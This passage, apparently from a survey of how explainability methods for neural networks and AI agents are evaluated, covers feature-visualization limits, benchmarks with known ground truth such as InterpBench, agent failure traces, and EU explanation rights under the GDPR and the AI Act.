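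which is the least exciting input, the most exciting input and the activation for each. She then uses some rule $D$ to predict the activation for every other input. If she always guesses the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, she can never be wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that for many kinds of function, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$ of such a kind, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind with the same visualization and

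$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof needs only simple functions. Suppose the input is a single pixel. One unit stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. Another rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Black minimizes both activations and white maximizes both, so the user may receive the same visualization for each unit. At a brightness of 0.5, one unit gives 0 and the other gives 1, so any prediction she makes will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. She cannot even tell whether the activation is closer to its minimum or its maximum, a problem that another of their theorems addresses.

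The table gives their results for ten kinds of function, with stronger assumptions further down.

| What the user knows about the function | Can she predict $f(x)$ exactly? | Approximately? | Can she tell if it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise average error | No | No | No |
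| It changes no faster than a known rate $L$ | No | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards like a bowl) | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

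The "No" for linear functions of several inputs may be surprising. Suppose one unit returns the brightness of the left of two pixels, and another returns 1 minus the brightness of the right one. A picture with a white left pixel and a black right pixel maximizes the output of both units, but when both pixels are white, the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0. With only one pixel there is no such ambiguity, because two points determine a line.

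For convex functions, the guaranteed error is smaller, a quarter of the range. Even among linear functions of two inputs, the user can often recover the function completely, and the "No" comes from the cases where she can't. In general, "No" means that a rule that works for one function will fail for another with the same visualization, not that people will usually predict wrongly.

In the row about trained networks, Geirhos and colleagues count a function as trained if it has the lowest possible average error on *some* set of data. In the proof, they choose the functions they need and then describe data whose correct answers match them. That data need not consist of photographs. The result also concerns the largest error at any input, which could be a pattern of noise that no camera would record. The row therefore does not show that ordinary training produces units whose visualizations mislead.

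Like a constructed failure, the theorems therefore rule out a guarantee without showing how often the method goes wrong in practice. Geirhos and colleagues replied that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could easily produce, but they left open how likely training is to produce them.

They did test one prediction that fits the theorems, that units with simpler behaviour should be easier to interpret. They started feature visualization from photographs that strongly excited a unit and measured how sharply the search changed direction between steps. They then compared these measurements for 84 units of Inception-V1 with scores from an earlier experiment on how well people understood the same units. People tended to score better on units where the search turned less at the start, with a correlation of $-0.36$ between turning and score. But the correlation was 0.02 when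 they measured how far the whole search strayed from a straight line. They called the evidence preliminary, and it seems too weak to connect the theorems with ordinary networks.

Experiments with people are more encouraging. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw visualizations for a unit and had to choose which of two photographs would excite it strongly. They did better than chance, and better still when they saw real photographs instead of visualizations. This is consistent with the theorems, because people may happen to guess well about the units that training on photographs produces. In the same study, stopping the search early, so that visualizations excited the unit only as much as photographs did, produced low-contrast pictures that hardly resembled anything meaningful. Extreme activations were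 therefore not the only problem.

Success on such tasks may still overstate what people understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examines a similar task in which participants also see images that barely excite the unit. In one example, those images show that the unit is not a corn detector, so participants could choose the right answer by elimination even if they could not say what the unit does detect.

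### Later work on ordinary networks

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, used a simpler test on five unmodified networks. They made pictures for the units that stand for classes, then had each network classify its own pictures. With the standard method, the networks assigned only 16% to 60% of the pictures to the intended class, depending on the network, even though the method had searched for pictures that excite those units. This shows that the problem is not limited to Inception-V1.

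They also largely fixed the problem with a method that adjusts a picture until the activations in several layers are distributed as they are for real images of the class, rather than exciting the unit as much as possible. The networks classified between 90% and almost 100% of the resulting pictures correctly. CLIP, a separate network, recognised 67% of the pictures made from one of the five networks, compared with 7% for the standard method and 69% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also found the new pictures easier to understand.

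These pictures would probably also do well on Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of activations, but that would be weak evidence, since the method works by matching activations. A picture might also include whatever the real images have in common, such as the grass under the cows. Görgün and colleagues reduce this risk for units inside the network by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit.

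Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a single best picture is the wrong goal. Searching for one tends to produce unnatural patterns, while collecting photographs that pass some threshold of activation tends to produce images that only just pass it. They propose drawing many images from a distribution that favours both natural and exciting ones:

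$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ among natural images, $s(x)$ is how strongly $x$ activates the chosen feature, $\beta$ sets the weight of $s(x)$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. They tested the method on DINOv3, a vision network, and report that it balances natural appearance with faithfulness to the network better than earlier methods.

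The formula also shows a way around the theorems. If we knew both distributions exactly, we could rearrange it to get

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \log Z\right]$$

so the whole distribution would determine the feature's response to every natural image, up to a constant and a scale. The most exciting image alone determines very little. In practice a user sees only a small sample from $q$, and has to guess the rest from what the images have in common.

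Older searches for a single best image can still give correct answers. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied one to a model that predicts brain responses. For a region that neuroscientists already associate with faces, the search repeatedly produced images that looked like faces. But the image with the highest predicted activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the paper warns against treating such images as evidence of what a region encodes. It recommends running the search several times and inspecting all the results instead of automatically choosing the one with the highest activation.

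## Testing explainers on models whose structure is known

Researchers could judge the face pictures from TRIBE v2 because neuroscientists already knew what the region responds to. To score an explainer, they need *ground truth*, a correct explanation known independently of the explainer, and they don't have one for ordinary networks. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) describes this as a contradiction in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. If we could extract the true importance of each feature from a black box, we wouldn't call it a black box or need an explainer.

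Without ground truth, it is hard to tell whether to blame the explainer or the model for a bad score. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem. Suppose LIME attributes an image network's answer of "bird" to the bird's body, and a tester blanks out the body to check. If the network still answers "bird", LIME may have been wrong, or the network may be reacting oddly to a picture with a hole in it.

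Researchers therefore build models whose workings they partly know. But *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the model from ground truth about the data, and ground truth about the data can mislead. In the Orange Skin dataset, for example, each case has ten random numbers and a label that depends only on the squares of the first four. A network trained on these cases might rely heavily on two of the four and pick up some noise from the other six. An explainer that reported this correctly would score worse if the tester compared its report with the formula that generated the data. Akhavan Rahnama concludes that only ground truth taken from the explained model avoids the blame problem.

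The tests below differ in whether the known structure was learned or added. This matters to anyone who thinks explainers should not have to explain added structure.

### A network that chooses which words to use

Camburu and colleagues used networks that predict the rating of a beer, from 0 to 1, from a written review. In each network, a selector reads the review and passes some of its words to a predictor, which produces the rating from those words alone. Both parts learned together from the ratings, without labels showing which words to select.

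Words that the selector leaves out can still affect the prediction, because its choice of which words to pass on can act as a signal. In an invented example from Camburu and colleagues, if a review contains "very good", the selector passes on only "very" and the predictor returns a rating of 1. If it contains "not good", the selector passes on only "not" and the rating is 0.1. If neither phrase is present but "good" is, the selector passes on "good" and the rating is 0.8. Otherwise it passes on nothing and the rating is 0.5. In the first two cases, "good" affects the rating although the predictor never receives it.

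To exclude such signals, Camburu and colleagues ran the selected words through the selector again. Let $S(x)$ be the words selected from review $x$, and let $p$ be the predictor, so that the whole network is $f(x) = p(S(x))$. If selecting again changes nothing, so that $S(S(x)) = S(x)$, then

$$f(S(x)) = p(S(S(x))) = p(S(x)) = f(x)$$

Deleting all the unselected words therefore leaves the rating unchanged. The "very good" review fails this check because the selector passes on nothing when it receives "very" alone. Camburu and colleagues discarded every review that failed. They counted a selected word as clearly relevant if removing it from the selection changed the rating by at least 0.1, and they also discarded reviews with no such word. These two filters left about 23% of the reviews for appearance, 12% for aroma and 20% for palate.

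They counted an error only when an explainer ranked an unselected word above a clearly relevant one. They did not penalise any ranking of the other selected words, because those might have been either important or noise. They tested LIME, SHAP and L2X, which trains a second network to pick a fixed number of words that carry as much information as possible about the model's output.

| Aspect | Explainer | Reviews with an unselected word ranked first | Reviews with any error | Average number of unselected words ranked too high |
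|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | LIME | 4.24% | 24.39% | 7.02 |
| Appearance | SHAP | 4.74% | 16.81% | 1.16 |
| Appearance | L2X | 6.58% | 28.85% | 3.54 |
| Aroma | LIME | 14.79% | 32.08% | 12.74 |
| Aroma | SHAP | 4.24% | 13.53% | 0.83 |
| Aroma | L2X | 12.95% | 31.61% | 4.41 |
| Palate | LIME | 2.92% | 13.93% | 3.48 |
| Palate | SHAP | 2.65% | 9.20% | 9.25 |
| Palate | L2X | 12.77% | 29.83% | 3.70 |

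SHAP did best on most measures, which is surprising because the test suits L2X better. L2X selects a small set of words meant to produce the same prediction by themselves, whereas LIME and SHAP score each word by its average effect. Camburu and colleagues suspected that L2X did worse because it requires the number of important words to be set in advance. They used 23, 18 and 13 for the three aspects, the average numbers of words that human annotators had highlighted.

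In one review, "gorgeous" was the only word clearly relevant to the palate rating. LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" first, and L2X did not rank "gorgeous" in its top 13 words. A person who assumed the network judged palate sensibly might well have accepted "mouthfeel" as an explanation.

However, the check deletes all the unselected words together, so it can miss one that matters when deleted alone. Suppose the selector in the invented example ignores "not" whenever "only" is also present. Given "not only good", it selects "good" and the rating is 0.8. Deleting both unselected words leaves "good", which gets the same rating, so the review passes the check. But deleting just "only" leaves "not good", and the rating falls to 0.1.

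If we treat missing words as deleted, the exact Shapley values are 0.23 for "only", 0.18 for "good" and $-0.12$ for "not". The test would record that SHAP ranked an irrelevant word first, even though "only" prevents the rating from falling. The penalty would be fair for L2X, because "good" is enough to produce the rating. Such reviews may be rare, but they could account for some of the errors recorded for LIME and SHAP.

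These networks are a hard case for separating learned structure from added structure. People designed the division into selector and predictor, but training determined what each part does, and nobody wrote a rule about "gorgeous". Since a model includes its architecture, the whole network counts as learned. LIME's errors on these networks count against it because its job is to describe how the output depends on the words, and training produced that dependence. A defender of LIME could reply that ordinary networks rarely ignore words completely, which is a reason not to expect the same error rates elsewhere.

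### Known sums and planted rules

In Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, the known part is a sum. Every model in the test has the form

$$F(x) = \sum_{j} f_j(x_{D_j})$$

where $D_j$ is a small group of features and $f_j$ can be any function of them. The true contribution of each group is the value of its term. Some of these models were 2,000 randomly generated formulas, such as $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1 x_4) + x_4/x_1$, which involved no learning. Others learned their terms from real data. These were generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and sums of small neural networks. Their earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), notes that such a model need not be readable by a person, as long as a program can extract the contributions.

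LIME and SHAP score each feature separately, so no single score corresponds to a term that mixes features. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up the explainer's scores for all features connected through shared terms. In the formula above, they would compare the sum of the scores for $x_1$ and $x_4$ with the value of the whole formula.

This is fair but lenient. The lender's majority vote mixes all three facts, so they would form one group, and any explainer whose scores added up to the output would get full marks. The earlier paper therefore also reports how closely the explainer's groups match the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match would be only 1/3 for the vote, so readers could see that full marks mean little there.

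The next table gives some of the results on real data. The numbers are average cosine distances between the true contributions and the explainer's, where 0 means the two point in the same direction.

| Data | LIME on GAM | LIME on network | SHAP on GAM | SHAP on network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.709 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS reoffending records | 0.781 | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
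| FICO credit records | 0.949 | 0.193 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| MNIST digits | not tested | 0.253 | not tested | 0.049 |

SHAP's low errors show that it estimates Shapley values accurately, but not that people should want Shapley values. If a model is a sum of contributions from separate groups of features, the exact Shapley values within each group add up to that group's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back, so exact Shapley values would score perfectly on any model in the test.

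The explainers made larger errors on the random formulas that had more features and more complicated interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer reasoned that an explainer that does badly on these formulas should not be expected to do well on ordinary networks, which have even more interactions. Their own results complicate this argument, because LIME did much worse on the GAMs than on the neural networks, although GAMs are usually considered simpler. A bad score on a simple model therefore did not predict an equally bad score on a network, even one that was also a sum.

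In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) planted a rule in the training data instead. For example, relabelling every review that mentions cotton candy as positive would teach a classifier to label "This cotton candy ruined my day" positive. In their experiments, they chose two words at random and gave reviews containing both words whichever label was rarer among those reviews. A good explanation of the classifier's prediction on a relabelled review should name those two words.

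The classifier had to learn the human-written rule from examples, so Sippy and colleagues could check whether its predictions were right but not how it made them. They kept a classifier only if it agreed with the rule on at least 90% of the affected reviews, and average agreement was 95%. They also trained logistic regressions and decision trees, whose decision processes they could inspect directly, and found that these models relied on the planted words every time.

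Sippy and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with a greedy method that looks for the words whose deletion changes the output most. The greedy method did best, or nearly best, on most of the black-box classifiers, but it did consistently worse on decision trees. If they had tested only on readable models, they would have recommended the wrong explainer for the black-box ones. Each combination of dataset and classifier used only five planted rules, all of the same simple kind, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

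A planted rule gives uncertain ground truth when words tend to occur together. If two words always appeared in the same reviews, the classifier could learn to use the one that was not in the rule, and an explainer that correctly named it would be marked wrong. Sippy and colleagues recommend averaging over many rules, so that no explainer is likely to score poorly through bad luck. But averaging wouldn't distinguish a faithful explainer from one that picked between the two words at random, because both would be marked right about half the time. The problem was probably mild in their data, where the highest correlation between any two words was 0.62.

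### Programs inside transformers

None of these tests checks whether an explainer correctly describes the steps of a computation. Researchers need a network whose steps they know to test that. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for a *circuit*, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular task.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr partly to test explainers on models whose structure is known. One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. For the text "xacx", it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr assigns each of these steps to a layer of a transformer and calculates the weights that carry it out. The resulting network represents each token with 14 numbers, each with a label.

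Such a network has the form of a transformer, but everything in it is added structure. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) objected that these networks are too unlike learned ones because most of their weights and activations are zero. They wanted networks that carry out known programs with weights found by training.

Their method relies on swapping. They run the network on one input but give one of its components the value it would have had on another input. Then they make the same swap in the program and train the network to give the same answer. For example, if we run the fraction program on "xacx" but take the marks from "aaaa", it returns 0 at every position, so the network should too. In symbols, the training reduces

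$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(H, b, s, V),\; \text{IntInv}(L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

where $H$ is the program, $L$ is the network, $b$ and $s$ are the two inputs, $V$ is a step of the program, $\Pi(V)$ is the component assigned to that step, and IntInv is the output after the swap.

This training doesn't prevent the rest of the network from doing part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the values of components that had no assigned step, and penalised the network if its output was then wrong. They trained each main model until it passed both kinds of test every time on held-out data. The collection contains 86 transformers, of which 85 follow programs written for Tracr and one follows a simplified circuit for deciding which name should complete a sentence.

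The weights of these networks are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's are. But when Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their values, some components outside the known circuits also affected the output. They acknowledged that the known circuits may not be entirely correct, although researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable.

They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, did poorly, but a version that used integrated gradients did about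 as well as ACDC.

In InterpBench, people chose the program and training found the weights. In Camburu and colleagues' networks, people chose only the division into parts, and training also determined what the parts did. A failure on InterpBench can therefore show that a method misses an algorithm that training has put into the weights, but not that training would have produced such a tidy algorithm without being forced to.

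*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that researchers have used Tracr and InterpBench to test whether methods find the right components, but not whether they correctly describe what those components do. It builds on InterpBench to test AI agents on the second task.

### Testing the score itself

Researchers can also use known circuits to find faults in the scores they rely on when they have no ground truth. To compute one common score, they replace all signals from outside the circuit, often with signals from another input, and measure how closely the output still matches the whole network's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the better of two circuits of equal size scores higher, where the better circuit is the one that reproduces more of the whole network's answers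 on new inputs.

One test began with known circuits from ten InterpBench networks, swapped some of their components for others, and compared the resulting circuits. When the replacement signals came from other inputs, the worse circuit scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. Replacing signals with zeros was much less reliable. On one task, an altered circuit scored higher than the better, known one in 71.7% of comparisons, and those altered circuits reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer answers than the known one.

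Geng and colleagues also tested circuits that four search methods had found in pretrained language models. The score gave the wrong choice in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when the replacement signals came from other inputs. They suggest that replacing signals puts a circuit in unfamiliar conditions, so the score partly reflects how well the circuit tolerates them. In support, they found that restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices they had selected.

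Some of the smaller disagreements may arise because the score compares probabilities, while the test of quality for most tasks compares only final answers. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two need not agree, but this difference could hardly explain a gap of 61 points. Researchers who search for circuits by maximising this score may therefore pass over a better circuit that their method has already found.

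### Measuring importance by removing parts

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take a different approach, in which they know the structure of the data but not that of the model. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Since a program draws the birds, it can draw the same bird again without its wings. The importance of a part $S_j$ is then the resulting change in the network's output:

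$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is not a strange input to the network. This removes much of the problem with blanking out part of a photograph, where the output may change because the image looks strange rather than because the part is missing. The network can be an ordinary one, even an inaccurate one, because the test concerns what the network does rather than what it should do.

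The 2026 framework extends the idea from colour pictures to silhouettes, time series and tables. To make a time series, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trace a bird's outline and record its distance from a central point. For tables, they use three features with values in steps of 0.01 and measure what happens when one feature drops by a single step. They test nine explainers, though not all of them on every kind of data. One of their measures is the overlap between true and reported importance, where 1 is perfect.

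| Data | Highest overlap | Lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 0.380 | LIME, 0.293 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.522 | Kernel SHAP, 0.007 |
| Tables | Gradient, 0.980 | LIME, 0.560 |

No explainer did well on all three, and their ranking also depends on the measure. On silhouettes, for example, LIME had the lowest overlap but was the best at separating important regions from randomly chosen ones. Kernel SHAP's result on time series may partly reflect how the researchers applied it, since they treated each of up to 1,251 time points as a separate feature.

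The larger difficulty is that removing one part at a time is itself a kind of explanation. For example, the majority vote refuses the lender's applicant $(1,1,1)$. Changing any one fact to 0 leaves two votes against her, so this ground truth would give all three facts an importance of zero. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, because they also count what happens when two or three facts change. Both sets of values correctly describe the same function, but they measure different things about it.

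For tables, for example, the ground truth is the response to a change of 0.01. A gradient measures almost the same thing, so its near-perfect score is unsurprising. Kernel SHAP compared the input with one in which every feature is zero, so its lower overlap of 0.601 doesn't show that it made that comparison badly. The framework is useful to someone who wants to know which explainer best predicts the effect of removing one part.

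### Whether built models resemble learned ones

The main objection to all these tests is that the models researchers build for them may differ from ordinary ones in ways that matter. Akhavan Rahnama raises it even against the interpretable models that avoid the blame problem, because the explainers were developed for black boxes. An explainer that describes a logistic regression perfectly may still fail on a large network. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) raises a separate objection, that comparison with ideal explanations can hide differences between models that make the same predictions, and proposes evaluating explanations without ground truth.

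The usual reply is that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient. Camburu and colleagues say this of their own test, and Lindner and colleagues take the same view of compiled networks. Gupta and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that methods that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench's small networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models.

This reply is right that success on a built model proves little, because the test is easy. Its claim about failure is less secure. Failure on a built model predicts failure on ordinary models only if the built model is easier in every way that matters to the explainer, and sometimes it isn't. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every test. They suggested that this could explain why subnetwork probing and plain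 edge attribution patching, which rely on gradients, did badly. If so, those methods failed because of how the networks were made, and might do better on a language model. Lindner and colleagues likewise accept that a method could depend on something that real models have and compiled ones lack.

What we can conclude from a failure therefore depends on its cause. If an explainer fails because features interact, we should expect it to have the same trouble in ordinary networks, where features interact all the time. A failure caused by nearly vanished gradients may be peculiar to the benchmark. Researchers could investigate by training InterpBench's networks a little less thoroughly and running the gradient methods again. They would be less certain of the results, though, because a network that sometimes fails the swapping tests may no longer follow the program they are using as ground truth.

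## When people need an explanation of the whole system

People who use AI agents, and people who want to challenge an automated decision, have the best reasons to ask about the whole system instead of the model. A benchmark like InterpBench scores a method against one network with one known answer. Even a method with a perfect score would not help a traveller whose agent booked the wrong flight because of a mistake in other software.

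### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with other software. The model reads a request, makes a plan and calls a tool, such as a flight search. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the model can read later. The tools, the memory and the loop are not part of the model's trained weights or architecture, so they lie outside the model.

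Zhu and colleagues accept that existing methods work on individual components of an agent, but they object that nobody knows how to combine the results. After a failure, an investigator might have a saliency map of an image, attention weights over some words and a log of tool calls, with no common scale for comparing a misread image with a badly chosen tool.

Her task is harder when an error causes a failure only several steps later. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent misperceives something at step $t$ without visible harm. The error limits its reasoning at step $t+2$, influences its choice of tool at $t+4$ and makes it fail at $t+7$. An explanation of the last step could be entirely correct and still leave out the mistake at step $t$. In a busy product, the agent may also be handling many requests at once, and some failures come from competition for computing resources rather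 than a bad decision.

They also argue that SHAP cannot divide credit among an agent's components, because Shapley values need a result for every subset of the components, and an agent without perception or planning usually can't do the task at all. This argument is partly right. If an agent has three components and succeeds only when all three are present, the Shapley formula gives each 1/3. The values exist, but they would be the same for every such agent, so they could not help anyone find a fault.

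An investigator could get more useful values by correcting components instead of removing them. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the agent succeeds after she replaces the outputs of the components in $S$ with correct ones, and 0 if it still fails. If only the search tool was wrong, it gets a value of 1 and the other components get 0. If two components were wrong and she has to correct both, each gets 1/2. This can be difficult in practice because she has to know what the correct outputs would have been.

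In *From Models to Systems*, Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) survey explanation methods for language models that use tools, and also call for explanations of systems. They want to know which tools a system used, how it used them, and how the results causally influenced what it did. A log alone can't meet the last requirement, because it records what a tool returned but not whether the agent would have acted differently if the tool had returned something else.

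### A late arrival with no fault in the model

Suppose a traveller in Lisbon asks an airline's agent for the cheapest flight that reaches Madrid before 17:00. The agent calls a search tool, which returns the arrival times and fares of two flights.

| Flight | Arrival time from the tool | Real arrival time in Madrid | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16:40 | 17:40 | €90 |
| B | 15:10 | 16:10 | €140 |

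The agent books flight A, and the traveller arrives 40 minutes after her deadline. According to the tool's documentation, it gives arrival times in the destination's local time. But a programmer forgot the conversion, so the tool returned Lisbon time, which is an hour behind Madrid.

A complete explanation of the model would show that it compared both times with 17:00, found that both flights qualified and chose the cheaper one. Every step was correct. Feature attribution might highlight "16:40" and "€90", which would also be correct. Neither explanation would reveal the cause of the failure, because nothing in the model's weights or input text indicated that 16:40 was Lisbon time.

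An investigator could find the cause by changing one part at a time. If she keeps the model and corrects the tool's output, the agent books flight B. If she keeps the faulty output and swaps in another competent model, the agent books flight A again. So the fault must be in the tool.

But she would need a reason to suspect the tool. The log of this run would look correct, with a sensible search followed by a booking that fits the results. Someone would have to compare 16:40 with the airline's timetable or read the tool's code. So even a full record of what an agent did may not be enough to explain why it failed.

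### Comparing feature attribution with records of the run

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared feature attribution with the study of traces, which are records of an agent's actions and observations. They began with ordinary classifiers that sorted job advertisements into IT and other work. When they altered the data slightly, the ranking of important features stayed more similar for a logistic regression (rank correlation 0.86) than for a small neural network (0.61). These figures measure stability rather than faithfulness, since a stable ranking can still be wrong.

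They then collected traces from two agents. One used OpenAI's o4-mini for 50 customer-service tasks from TAU-bench Airline, such as changing a booking. The other used GPT-4.1 for 33 tasks from AssistantBench, which involve finding information on the web. Both models date from 2025, so the success rates don't show what current agents can do. They gave each trace to GPT-5, without saying whether the agent had succeeded, and had it judge whether the agent had violated each of six requirements. The table gives the results for TAU-bench Airline.

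| Requirement | Failed runs that violated it | Successful runs that violated it | Success rate with a violation | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act in line with the goal | 63% | 42% | 52% | 72% |
| Keep track of the situation | 53% | 19% | 38% | 74% |
| Make valid tool calls | 32% | 45% | 70% | 57% |
| Notice errors and recover | 68% | 68% | 62% | 63% |
| Choose suitable tools | 26% | 29% | 64% | 61% |
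| Follow a coherent plan | 21% | 13% | 50% | 64% |

Losing track of the situation was the clearest sign of failure. It was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and the success rate was 36 percentage points lower when it happened, a relative reduction of 49%. Invalid tool calls were more common in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were minor errors, perhaps made by agents attempting more complicated things.

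The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. They correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper's summary of the same benchmark lists 22 failures and 28 successes. Fisher's exact test on the first set of counts gives $p \approx 0.03$, which is weak evidence with six requirements to compare.

On AssistantBench, the agent chose an unsuitable tool in 15 of 31 failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues treat this mistake as decisive, but even if tool choice had nothing to do with success, there would be about a 29% chance that neither successful run included it. They also report an accuracy of 17%, much higher than the 6% of runs that succeeded (2 of 33), possibly because the benchmark gives partial credit.

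To include SHAP in the comparison, they trained a logistic regression to predict success on TAU-bench Airline from the six judgements, and ran SHAP on the regression. Acting in line with the goal had the highest average score (0.473), followed by keeping track of the situation (0.422) and making valid tool calls (0.415). They concluded that attribution can summarise which violations tend to go with failure, but can't show where a particular run went wrong.

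That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment was almost certain to support it. SHAP was applied to six yes-or-no judgements about each run, with no information about the steps, so it could not identify a particular step. It also explained the logistic regression, not o4-mini. A better test would apply attribution to the language model at each step and compare how quickly engineers found mistakes with both the scores and the trace against how quickly others found them with the trace alone.

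### A phone contract and a credit score

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, describes a case about a customer's legal right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile operator refused the customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it, and the court enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

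The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22) that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. One suitable way is to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Giving the customer an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, notes that a detailed description of every stage would not be enough either.

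A company can't refuse to disclose information just by claiming it is a trade secret. It has to give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The judgment concerns the procedure rather than the model. According to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen, the customer can ask how the company used personal data by automated means to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile". That covers every automated step between the data and the result, so a company that calculates scores with a hand-written formula has the same duty to explain as one that uses a neural network.

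The difference would matter to the renter, whom the model alone would have accepted but the lender's consistency rule turned down. The lender could truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her if she had owned her home, or if the bureau had not reported a default. She could then dispute the bureau's record. Changing either fact would not change the model's output, so explaining the model alone would not explain why she was turned down.

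The legal boundary can still leave out part of the system, because Dun & Bradstreet calculated the score but the operator refused the contract. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court in a 2023 case treated credit scoring as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on the score. A customer might therefore get a full explanation of her score from the scoring company and still not know what score the operator required.

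### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. These include systems for employment, education and access to essential services such as credit.

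The organisation that used the system then has to explain what part the system played in the "decision-making procedure" and what the decision's main elements were. This explanation covers more than the system, because the procedure can include people. If a loan officer refuses someone after looking at a risk score and an employment history, the lender has to explain what part the score played. The GDPR provision in the Austrian case, by contrast, concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

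It is less clear how much the applicant would learn about the model. A lender might tell her that a low score was the main reason for its decision without explaining why the score was low. Courts will probably have to settle whether the "main elements" of a decision include the reasons for a score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. The applicant would find that difficult without knowing the reasons for her score.

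An opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the new right may add little in practice to the older one in the GDPR. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. It would therefore matter most when the GDPR right does not apply, for example because a person made the final decision and considered more than the score.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the article and that date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then.

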